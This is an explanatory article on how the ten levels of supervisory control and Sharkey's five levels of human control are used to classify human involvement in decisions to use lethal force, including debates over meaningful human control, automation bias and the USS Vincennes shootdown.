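# Levels of human supervisory control applied to decisions to use lethal force

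## What is supervisory control, and what are its ten levels?

In supervisory control, a person gives commands to a process, and gets feedback from it, through a computer. The person sets goals and watches, while the computer does the moment-to-moment work. Pilots of modern airliners work this way, as do operators in power stations and some missile batteries. In 1978 two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, divided the range from manual to fully automatic operation into ten levels. Writers on weapons later used these levels to describe how much of a decision to use lethal force passes to a computer. One of these writers, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, reworked the ten levels into five.

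*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) distinguishes a strict sense of supervisory control from a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer runs its own control loop. It reads its sensors, calculates how far the process is from the goal, moves motors or valves to reduce the difference, and reads the sensors again. The operator sets the starting conditions, monitors the result and makes occasional adjustments. In the looser sense, the computer combines raw data into a display and turns a short command into detailed actions, but the supervisor gets no immediate feedback. In both senses, the computer is an intermediary between the person and the process, much as a knowledgeable assistant would be.

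Supervisory control was still new enough in 1984 that Sheridan and Hennessy called their own profession novices at designing for it. Engineers had started with dials and levers, then came to treat person and machine as a single control loop in which the person operated the controls continuously. Computers removed the need for continuous manual control, but people still had to exercise judgment. In Sheridan and Hennessy's view, a supervised system therefore remains vulnerable to the supervisor's errors in decision-making.

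### The problem under the sea

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remotely operated machines that search the seabed, recover objects and handle tools. Divers were reaching depths at which the work put their lives at risk, which was a good reason to send machines instead. But the teleoperators of the 1970s sensed poorly in murky water and had clumsy arms, and delay and noise on the link made them even harder to steer directly. A robot that did the whole job alone would not have needed steering, but Sheridan and Verplank judged that neither the devices nor the understanding needed to build one existed yet, as *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts. They proposed giving the machine part of the job, and their levels of automation listed how large that part could be.

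An experimental system from the same MIT laboratory illustrates this. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a short string of commands: grip, turn half a revolution, pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance as it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, so the program went back and turned again. Once the resistance was lower, the nut was free and control returned to the operator. The operator could also take back control of the arm at any point by pulling on the control stick.

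### The ten levels

The table puts the scale into plain words, following the short version that most authors now reprint. Each number is an automation level.

| Automation level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything: finding the options, choosing, acting |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing among them, and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing from the shortlist, and acting |
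| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking or leaving the suggestion, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited time, unless the person objects | Objecting before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person if asked | Asking |
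| 9 | Acts, then informs the person if its own program so determines | Waiting for a report that may not come |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

For weapons, the most important changes in control come at automation levels 5 and 6. Up to level 4, the person carries out the action. At level 5, the computer carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action, so an operator who has looked away from the screen has in effect consented. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The American Patriot air-defence missile system can operate either way. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch, while in automatic mode the operator has a short time to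 reject it.

A weapon's automation level depends on how its crew has set it, so the same machine can operate at two levels in one afternoon. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching a Patriot to automatic mode as trading control to the computer. This differs from sharing control, where the operator and computer handle different parts of the task at the same time. The paper reports a similar range in the older Missile Minder, a command system that recommended which air-defence unit should take on which threat. Its operators could treat the recommendation as advice or let the system generate the commands for an air battle automatically.

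Automation levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns after the action. This difference matters in work on the seabed, where a supervisor who learns of a mistake can often correct it at the next step, but it matters much less when the action is an attack.

### The wording of 1978 and the wording of 2000

Most later authors take the list from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, though many of them credit the 1978 report, whose version is somewhat different. According to Johnson and colleagues, the original was a three-page table with columns for the description of each level, what the human does and what the computer does. Arrows between the human and computer columns showed which steps had to come before others. Sheridan and Verplank built each level from a few elements: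 request options, get options, select an action, approve it, start it, and tell the human about it. The 2000 list reduces each level to one line, usually about the computer, and omits the arrows.

It also drops the table's original title, which limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". Automation level 10 therefore meant full autonomy over only one of the many steps in a long task. An attack also has many steps, since someone or something has to find the target, identify it, weigh the harm to bystanders, pick a weapon and choose the moment.

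The bottom of the scale changed only slightly between the 1978 and 2000 versions. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases the lowest levels of the 1978 scale as the person doing everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. That fits a teleoperator, because no one can move its arm without a machine. In the 2000 wording, the computer gives no assistance, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.

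The change at automation level 6 is larger. In 1978 the computer selected an action and informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In 2000 it allows the human "a restricted time to veto". The earlier phrase describes a supervisor with time to look into the matter, and the later one describes a deadline. A system that gave its operator a few seconds would satisfy the second wording and plainly fail the first, yet both count as level 6, and an author who cites the 1978 report for a veto under time pressure is citing something that its level 6 did not contain. (The 1978 scheme had a gap here as well. Johnson and colleagues point out that its list of elements includes no "stop", although level 6 depends on one.)

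The change probably came before 2000. Hawley and colleagues print a nearly identical list, which includes the restricted time and is adapted from a work Sheridan published in 1992. If they kept Sheridan's wording for that level, then he restricted the time himself, some years before the paper usually credited with the change.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The more important new idea in the 2000 paper was to divide the work into four stages, modelled on how people process information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers could automate each stage to a different degree.

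Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects another aircraft on a converging path and tells the crew which manoeuvre to fly. Normally the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, but Airbus developed a version in which the autopilot flies it. Save (2014), in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, compared the two for a European air-traffic research project and found that the decision stage was equally automated in both, since the computer picks the manoeuvre either way. The only change was a large increase in automation at the action stage, from step-by-step support to automatic execution of the whole sequence. Save argues that the crew is still in the loop because it monitors the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot, though some people outside the cockpit concluded that the pilot was "no longer in the loop".

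Save's project also found that the ten levels do not fit all four stages neatly, because Sheridan and Verplank wrote them with decisions in mind. Gathering radar data, for example, has no obvious counterpart to a veto. After studying 26 automated functions, the project drew up a separate scale for each stage. Above the manual level, there are five levels for acquiring information, five for analysing it, six for deciding and eight for acting.

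In military work, Cummings and colleagues class monitoring friendly forces and surveillance networks as acquisition, merging data from different sources as analysis, and planning and allocating resources as decision. They illustrate analysis with two displays for matching missiles to missions. One, which they place at automation level 2, gives the operator detailed data on missiles and missions with only light filtering. The other, at level 3, uses a search algorithm to narrow the possible matches and shows them graphically. In early trials, military users found the detailed display too much work and felt that the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem fully.

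An armed drone, for example, could have cameras that track everything that moves in a valley and software that labels each track as a tank, a truck or a car, without human involvement. An officer studies the labelled tracks and picks one, and the missile then steers itself to the target. This drone is highly automated in acquisition, analysis and action, but hardly at all in the selection of the target. Someone who calls it "mostly autonomous" and someone who says that a human decides may both be describing it accurately. When people argue over a weapon's level of automation, they usually mean the decision stage, and the argument is clearer if they say so.

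### What the scale was for

Sheridan and Verplank used the levels to list the design options open to an engineer. Their table did not rank those options by merit or address law or ethics. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, report that Sheridan repeated in 2018 that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". Johnson and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Sheridan that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than he and his colleagues expected.

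Experience with automation supports the refusal to rank the levels. According to Cummings and colleagues, too high a level erodes the operator's skills and makes it slow and difficult to diagnose a failure and take over, while too low a level overloads people with routine tasks under time pressure and exposes the work to human bias and inconsistency. Save describes a tool that helps air traffic controllers space out arriving aircraft. One version told the controller roughly how much time an aircraft needed to gain or lose. A more automated version gave the exact speed and the exact time to begin the descent, and in principle it produced a more orderly sequence. The controllers in the test preferred the rougher advice. Terrain and local constraints often ruled out the exact instructions, and once the controllers departed from them, the tool no longer helped.

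Designers and researchers still classify systems by the ten levels, usually placing them in the middle of the range. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on software that explores data jointly with a person. The software in these papers falls into only five of the ten levels. In 20 of the papers, it offers a few options, which is level 3. At the highest level in the review, the software acts and then informs the person.

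### Terms from the debate on weapons

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, and it produces two kinds of error. An error of omission happens when a person misses something because the computer did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks an ambulance that the software failed to mark. An error of commission happens when a person acts on wrong advice despite having contrary evidence at hand, as when software labels a tractor as a rocket launcher and the analyst approves the strike even though the video shows a tractor. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a computer's answer even when it is the better one.

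A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, lists or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. At the decision stage, it operates at automation levels 2 to 4. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting means choosing what or whom to attack, and engaging means applying force to the target. A person still activates the weapon and may have set in advance where and for how long it can operate.

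Soldiers, diplomats and campaigners often describe human control more loosely, in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if no attack happens until that person acts, "on the loop" if the weapon will attack unless the person steps in, and "out of the loop" if the person has no chance to step in. These terms correspond roughly to automation levels 1 to 5, level 6, and levels 7 to 10, respectively. A weapon with a human on the loop can still be an autonomous weapon system under the definition above, because it needs no further intervention to fire. Engineers use "loop" differently. In Sheridan's strict sense of supervisory control, the computer closes the control loop, so an officer who approves every launch of a self-guiding missile is outside it, although people debating weapons would call that officer "in the loop".

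International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, is the body of treaties and customary rules that govern the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its principles apply to every attack, whatever the level of automation. Distinction requires the parties to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

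## How did ten levels of automation become five levels of weapon control?

By early 2014 the American and British governments had both promised to keep people in charge of weapons, without explaining what those people would do. American policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a British minister had told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. In *Losing control of our humanity*, Sharkey and Brehm (2014) objected that such a promise could mean as little as pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon before its mission. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, and Maya Brehm was a consultant to Article 36, a British organisation that had begun to press for "meaningful human control" in 2013. They used research on supervisory control to set out five types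 of control, from a human choosing the target to a program operating without human involvement.

Sheridan and Verplank had listed design options and left engineers to choose among them. Sharkey and Brehm judged how acceptable each of their levels was, because they wanted governments to prohibit the weapons at the bottom of the scale.

### From selecting to deliberating

In the February 2014 article, a human at control level 1 "engages with and selects a target and initiates any attack". At the end of March, Sharkey presented the scheme in Geneva to a meeting of experts convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross. In his summary in the meeting's report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the human "deliberates about a target before initiating any attack". Control level 2 also changed: the program now provides a list of targets instead of suggesting alternative ones. The summary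 cites Sharkey's article "Towards a principle for the human supervisory control of robot weapons", published later that year in the Italian journal *Politica & Società*, as the source of the scheme.

A person can select a target in a second by glancing at a screen and clicking on a shape, but deliberating takes time and information. Sharkey and Brehm had already asked for both in their comments on control level 1, so the March wording moved the standard into the definition without raising it. An officer who picked a target in haste was still at control level 1 under the February wording, though doing the job badly. Under the March wording, that officer is not at control level 1 and does not fit any other level, since no program has listed or selected anything.

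The change also makes the level harder to observe. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe how tasks are divided between the human and the computer, so an inspector can find a system's level by looking at its screens and settings. These don't show whether an officer deliberated, because an officer might deliberate when it is quiet but react by reflex to the same screen under pressure.

In *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) presented the classification as a replacement for the terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" weapons. He argued that if governments described weapons by the human's part in the attack, it would be easier to see who commands what and who is responsible. He also based his case on the psychology of human decisions, which had played a smaller part in the 2014 article.

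In April 2018 Sharkey put the scheme before the governments negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. His working paper, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, repeats the five levels of March 2014 almost word for word and adds a short primer on human reasoning and a list of conditions for meaningful control. Sharkey also spoke at a side event that week, where Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) still recorded his top level as human engagement in the selection of targets, the older idea of level 1.

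Amoroso, Sauer, Sharkey and two others published another version in 2018 in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. In it, the human deliberates before "any and every attack". The extra words mean that, for a weapon that can strike several times, deliberating once at launch does not cover the later strikes. Amoroso and colleagues offer the levels as a basis for discussion and warn against treating them as absolutes.

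### Matching the two scales

Amoroso and colleagues name Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels as the source of the five, but they do not show which of the ten correspond to each of the five. The match in this table is therefore an interpretation based on comparing the wording of the two scales.

| Control level | Who does what | Nearest automation levels | What the match loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | 1 | How much the computer helps with watching and aiming |
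| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses | 2–3 | Whether the list is complete or a shortlist |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve | 4–5 | Whether the human or the computer then carries out the attack |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | 6 | Little in the wording, since both scales restrict the time |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a human | 7–10 | Whether, and on what terms, the machine reports what it did |

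Level 1 on the automation scale and level 1 on Sharkey's control scale are less alike than they look. At automation level 1 the computer gives no help, but Sharkey and Brehm observe that a computer program mediates human control of almost all modern weapons. Sharkey's scale covers only the decision stage, so a drone pilot who gets a lot of computer help with watching and aiming can still be at control level 1.

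Combining automation levels 2 and 3 removes a difference that could matter a lot in war. If a program lists every vehicle in a village, an officer can see that the list includes an ambulance. If it shows only the three most suspicious vehicles, the officer has to trust whatever rule excluded the rest. Both count as control level 2 because a human chooses from a list in each case.

For control level 4, Sharkey used the phrase "restricted time to veto" from the 2000 list rather than the 1978 wording. He objects to this level partly because the short deadline leaves no room for doubt, and partly because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Giving the operator an hour to object would address the first objection, but the system would still attack if the operator had fallen asleep.

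Control level 5 includes both weapons that report each strike immediately and weapons that never report. A report comes too late to stop the attack it describes, but it can lead an officer to halt the next one, send help to the wounded or find out why the software chose that target. An army whose weapons never reported would have trouble investigating its own mistakes.

### A truck near houses

In Sharkey's working paper, a hasty observer mistakes people loading muckrakes on to a truck for people loading rifles. Suppose a drone with one missile is circling a village, and such a truck is standing thirty metres from a row of houses. An officer is watching from a distant command post.

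At control level 1, which Sharkey calls the ideal, the drone flies where the officer sends it and returns live video, but its software does not mark targets. If the officer does nothing, there is no attack. The officer notices the truck, watches the men load it, asks for a view from another angle, and finds out whether anyone is in the houses. The officer may conclude that the long objects are tools, or decide to wait until the truck is on an open road.

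At control level 2, the software searches the video of the whole village and lists four possible targets: the truck, a van, a shed and a motorcycle. The officer can look at each and choose one or none. If the officer does nothing, there is again no attack. Sharkey thinks this could be acceptable, provided the officer deliberates about each target and could reject the whole list. He is especially wary of ranked lists, because a hurried officer tends to take whatever is at the top.

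At control level 3, the officer sees a single box around the truck, a label that reads "weapons transport", and two buttons. The officer no longer compares alternatives and only decides whether to agree with the system's choice. The missile stays on the drone until someone presses "approve", so the people in the houses are still safe if the officer does nothing. Sharkey nevertheless calls this level unacceptable because, he argues, it produces automation bias.

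The system is at control level 4 if a countdown appears beside the box. The officer sees the same truck and label, and has perhaps fifteen seconds to cancel before the drone fires. It fires even if the officer is looking at another screen, or cannot tell a rake from a rifle and wants a closer look. At control level 3, an undecided officer would delay the attack. Sharkey calls level 4 unacceptable too, and adds that it undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians.

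At control level 5, the drone finds the truck, classifies it and fires. The officer makes no decision about this truck and may see the explosion on the video, read a report or learn nothing. Any human decision came earlier, when someone sent the drone to the area with a description of what to attack. Sharkey considers this unacceptable because the weapon autonomously chooses the target and applies force to it.

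### The verdicts and the five conditions

Judgments of control level 3, in which a person approves a target chosen by the machine, have changed more than those of the other levels. Sharkey and Brehm rejected it in February 2014, but in March Sharkey told the Red Cross meeting that it could be acceptable with adequate time for deliberation. He rejected it again in the 2018 working paper, citing an experiment on automation bias in the control of missiles. Yet the Böll report, which he co-wrote that year, proposed prohibiting most autonomous weapons and requiring human control "at a minimum of level 3". Anyone who cites Sharkey for the view that such approval is never enough should therefore specify the text.

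He ends the working paper with five conditions that he considers necessary for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. know the target area and its context fully when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to changes since the planning of the attack, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm could follow;
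5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These conditions are close to the requirements that Sharkey and Brehm had attached to control level 1 four years earlier. By 2018 they had become a general test, and its result doesn't always match the control level. An officer who picks out the truck unaided from a blurred image, under pressure to fire before it moves, fails at least the first and fourth conditions, although no program selected the target. Conversely, an officer with clear video and an hour to spare could meet all five while considering a target that the software had proposed. The second case fits Sharkey's milder verdict of March 2014 better than his blanket rejection of control level 3, unless automation bias persists however much time people have.

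The fifth condition applies to every level, including the first. Even if the operator deliberated carefully before launching a missile, a child may run out of a house while it is in the air.

### Aborting is different from vetoing

In 2019 two of Sharkey's co-authors on the Böll report, Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples Federico II, published their own version of the scale in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* They keep the February 2014 idea of control level 1, in which the human engages with targets and selects them. They describe their other changes, at control levels 4 and 5, as slight.

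At Sharkey's control level 4, the human has limited time to veto a target before the attack. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's version, the program "selects and engages targets" under the supervision of a human who can override its choices and abort the attack even after it has begun.

Suppose the drone announces the truck as its target and waits fifteen seconds. An officer with only a veto who sees a child in the twelfth second can cancel the attack before the drone fires, but in the sixteenth second it is too late. An officer with an abort power instead may get no announcement or wait, and first hear of the truck when the missile is already in flight. But if the missile needs twenty seconds to arrive and accepts commands in flight, the officer can steer it into an empty field until shortly before impact. After impact, the officer can use the abort power only to protect the next target.

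Neither a veto nor an abort power is always stronger. A veto's value depends on the length of the countdown and what the officer can learn in that time. An abort power depends on flight time, a working data link and a weapon that can still change course. The crew of a gun that shoots down artillery shells has almost no chance to abort a single interception, though they can switch the gun off if it starts to malfunction.

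Amoroso and colleagues had treated this as a real difference in their 2018 report, which classified defences against incoming shells and missiles, such as the German MANTIS. MANTIS is said to run routinely at control level 3, with a human approving every attack. But it can also operate alone, and in an emergency people hardly ever have time to veto an interception. Amoroso and colleagues therefore put most such systems at control level 5. They acknowledged that an operator could shut a system down, but judged that this "falls short of exercising a veto power on each individual attack".

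A year later Amoroso and Tamburrini put MANTIS at control level 4, along with the American Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome. The weapons had not changed, but this version of level 4 requires a supervisor who can override and abort, which a crew with an off-switch can arguably do even if it has no time to veto each shot. The new wording also simplified the recommendations. The 2018 report rejected control level 5 but had to make an exception for missile defences, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini could reject level 5 and attach the exception to level 4. But the new wording also puts a crew that can do little more than switch off a gun at the same level as an officer who watches every missile and can divert it.

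American policy prefers the word "judgment" to "control", partly on the grounds that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates the judgment that people exercise over the use of force from their ability to terminate an engagement. An officer who can abort an attack but has never looked at the target could also have control while exercising little judgment.

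### What "without human involvement" leaves out

The rewording of control level 5 looks smaller. In Sharkey's version, a program selects a target and attacks "without human involvement". Amoroso and Tamburrini write "without further human involvement" and have the program follow mission goals that people set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon. The second wording is more accurate, because someone has to launch even the most independent weapon and set what it looks for.

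Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* why the phrase "program selects target" is ambiguous at any level. Armed forces select targets in stages, narrowing a large pool of candidates. An operator might choose the category, such as trucks that carry rockets, and leave the weapon to find a particular one. The program selects a target alone only if "selection" means the last stage rather than the whole process, and that narrower meaning leaves out everything the operator contributed.

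More detailed mission goals leave fewer decisions to the program. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider missiles that a crew fires in a salvo at a line of tanks and that coordinate in flight so that no two hit the same tank. They place this attack at control level 1 because a human identified the line of tanks and ordered its destruction, even though each missile could be said to choose its own tank, which would suggest level 5. They judge differently when an operator marks out an area, known as a kill box, and the missile searches it for a target, as the British Brimstone missile could. The operator would have good reason to believe that the box contained targets, since Brimstone could not circle and wait for one, but the missile would make the final choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and decline to make an exception for it.

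An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified version with laser guidance, so that a human could select the target. This gave the missile a mode at control level 1 in addition to its existing mode at or near level 5.

### Other ways of dividing the decision

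Recent writers have also divided up the decision to use force without using five levels. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still uses the categories "in the loop" and "on the loop". Its definition of an on-the-loop weapon is closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's control level 4 than to Sharkey's, because it includes a power to override but no deadline. "In the loop" then has to cover control levels 1 to 3, so the officer who spends an hour studying the truck gets the same label as the one who clicks "approve" after two seconds.

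*Warfare* (2026) adds a fourth loop beyond full autonomy, which no system has reached yet. According to the paper, even artificial general intelligence might not qualify. Its scale begins with weapons that do not work without a human, such as a pistol, followed by semi-autonomous systems in which a human can always intervene, such as a self-aiming rifle that may decide when to shoot, but only at a target that a human has selected. On Sharkey's scale this rifle would be at or near control level 1, because his levels depend much more on who chose the target than on who chose when to shoot.

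The US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes as typical, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. It therefore covers control levels 4 and 5 but not levels 1 to 3, and the drone with the countdown is an autonomous weapon. Sharkey's working paper describes only level 5 as autonomous in the critical functions. Two delegates could therefore agree to ban "autonomous weapons" but disagree about whether the ban covers the drone with the countdown.

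Lundgren and Wood report that the UN expert group has now agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one. They find such definitions too broad to be very useful on their own, because the definitions also cover landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. They propose a basic definition to which people can add the details they need for a particular purpose, such as a level of autonomy.

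*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, proposes four pillars for the use of lethal autonomous weapons rather than ranked levels: certification, authority, restriction and accountability. For the truck near the houses, they would presumably raise questions such as who certified the drone for use in villages, who had the authority to send it, what limits they set on where and when it could fire, and who answers for the strike.

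## Does human deliberation lead to sound targeting decisions?

Sharkey bases his preference for control level 1 on a theory of how people think. In his 2018 working paper, he divides human reasoning into automatic processes, which are fast and handle practised tasks such as riding a bicycle, and deliberative processes, which are slow and handle tasks such as making diplomatic decisions. He takes the distinction from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the two System 1 and System 2. Automatic processes run first. People can override them, but deliberation takes up attention and memory, so stress or pressure for a quick answer easily disrupts it. Sharkey therefore expects an officer in a hurry to fall back on automatic reasoning, especially when a machine has already suggested a target.

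Sharkey lists four weaknesses of automatic reasoning. People suppress doubt, so they see a possibly legitimate target as a legitimate one. They invent causes and intentions, like the observer who mistook the muckrakes for rifles. They tend to accept a suggestion and then look for information that confirms it, which is how he explains automation bias. They also build a story from the evidence they have without asking what is missing. For example, they might take a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf hunting his goats.

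The argument also has a gap, because an officer whose camera shows only the man could think about the picture for an hour and never find the wolf. The officer needs a wider view, and deliberation helps only if it leads someone to ask for one.

The four weaknesses can also affect deliberate thinking. As evidence of confirmation bias, Sharkey cites a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. The participants had to think about each study, because they read about its methods, read criticisms of it and wrote down their own assessments. Each side still found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and both sides reported holding their original view more strongly afterwards.

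Kahneman called his two systems "fictitious characters", and some psychologists doubt that two systems exist. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the evidence did not establish them, and David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in 2018. Two-system theorists group together processes that are fast, unconscious, effortless and hard to control, but a process often has some of these features without the others. A practised driver, for example, steers effortlessly but on purpose. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who defend the distinction, define deliberation by its use of working memory. They hold that automatic reasoning only tends to be fast and prone to error, so fast reasoning can be right and slow reasoning can be wrong.

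Sharkey's argument still holds against much of this, because it depends only on the claim that haste and distraction make people worse at weighing evidence. But the psychology doesn't show that an officer who does deliberate will avoid the four weaknesses.

### When quick judgment works

People in dangerous jobs often decide well with little deliberation. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about more than 150 decisions they had made at fires. In most cases, the commander recognised the fire as a familiar kind, thought of the usual response, imagined carrying it out to check for problems, and gave the order without comparing options. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

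Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a targeting decision from the 1991 Gulf War. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley of the British destroyer HMS Gloucester saw a radar blip moving from the Kuwaiti coast towards the fleet. American attack aircraft returned along the same route at about the same speed. Riley felt sure almost at once that the blip was a missile, and the ship shot it down in under two minutes. He was right, but he could not explain how he had known. Klein eventually proposed that the missile flew lower than the aircraft and so emerged from the radar clutter farther from the coast, and that Riley had watched enough aircraft return to sense the difference.

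Kahneman was known for studying errors of intuition and Klein for studying its successes, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Firefighters and chess players usually have both, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is correct.

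Targeting meets these conditions unevenly. An air-defence officer who has watched hundreds of routine flights may well learn what an ordinary one looks like. A drone crew has less chance to learn, because it may never find out who was in the building it hit. Fighters who dress and travel like civilians also offer few reliable cues. Unreliable cues are as bad for slow reasoning as for fast reasoning. If an officer spends an hour considering whether some men "move like fighters", the cue may still be worthless.

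### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks with other data and displayed them, but the crew chose the target and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key. The case therefore most closely matches control level 1.

For the Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared testimony from the crew of the Vincennes with the ship's data tapes. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, 27 minutes late. It flew towards the Vincennes, which was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. A crew member responsible for identifying aircraft briefly picked up a transponder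 code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. Fogarty's team thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew member had selected the airliner on his console, but the device that read the codes did not follow it automatically and still covered the airfield. The ship's main computer received only a civilian-type code from the airliner, though military aircraft could send that type too.

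After the announcement, nearly everyone took the aircraft for a fighter. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At about 15 miles, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed the reports on because he had "no reason to doubt them". When Rogers decided to fire, he had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for less than four minutes, and he had spent most of that time watching the speedboats.

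Navy medical officers suggested that stress had led the petty officer to "scenario fulfillment," meaning he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) blames the USS Vincennes's 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on a badly designed display that left the crew to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. She relies on other writers rather than on the official inquiry, and the inquiry supports only part of her account. The large screens that Captain Rogers used could not show changes in altitude, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended a way to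 mark aircraft on them as ascending or descending. But individual operators' consoles gave the correct altitude, and an operator who looked twice, a few seconds apart, would have seen it rising. Cummings also describes the airliner as climbing away from the ship, but it was climbing towards the ship, which was one reason it looked like a threat.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that it did and that the crew rejected this output, and treats the case as algorithm aversion. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this was still a matter for human judgment. Aegis did provide accurate data on altitude and transponder codes, and Fogarty's team thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. The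 crew therefore disregarded accurate data from Aegis, but it gave them no recommendation to reject.

They don't seem to have distrusted Aegis either. The admiral who approved the engagement by radio had no data link to check the report, and Fogarty's team listed his confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, decided that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

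The same history gives another explanation for the report of a descent. The computer had changed the airliner's track number during the flight and given the old number to an American navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, the answer he got correctly described the jet, not the airliner. Fogarty's team had ruled out one kind of mix-up between track numbers, but their timeline shows an operator briefly calling up the old number and getting an aircraft 110 miles away. If this later account is right, the system's design deserves more blame than the inquiry gave it, though not for the reason Cummings gives. The account is less able to explain why the petty officer kept reporting a descent mile after mile.

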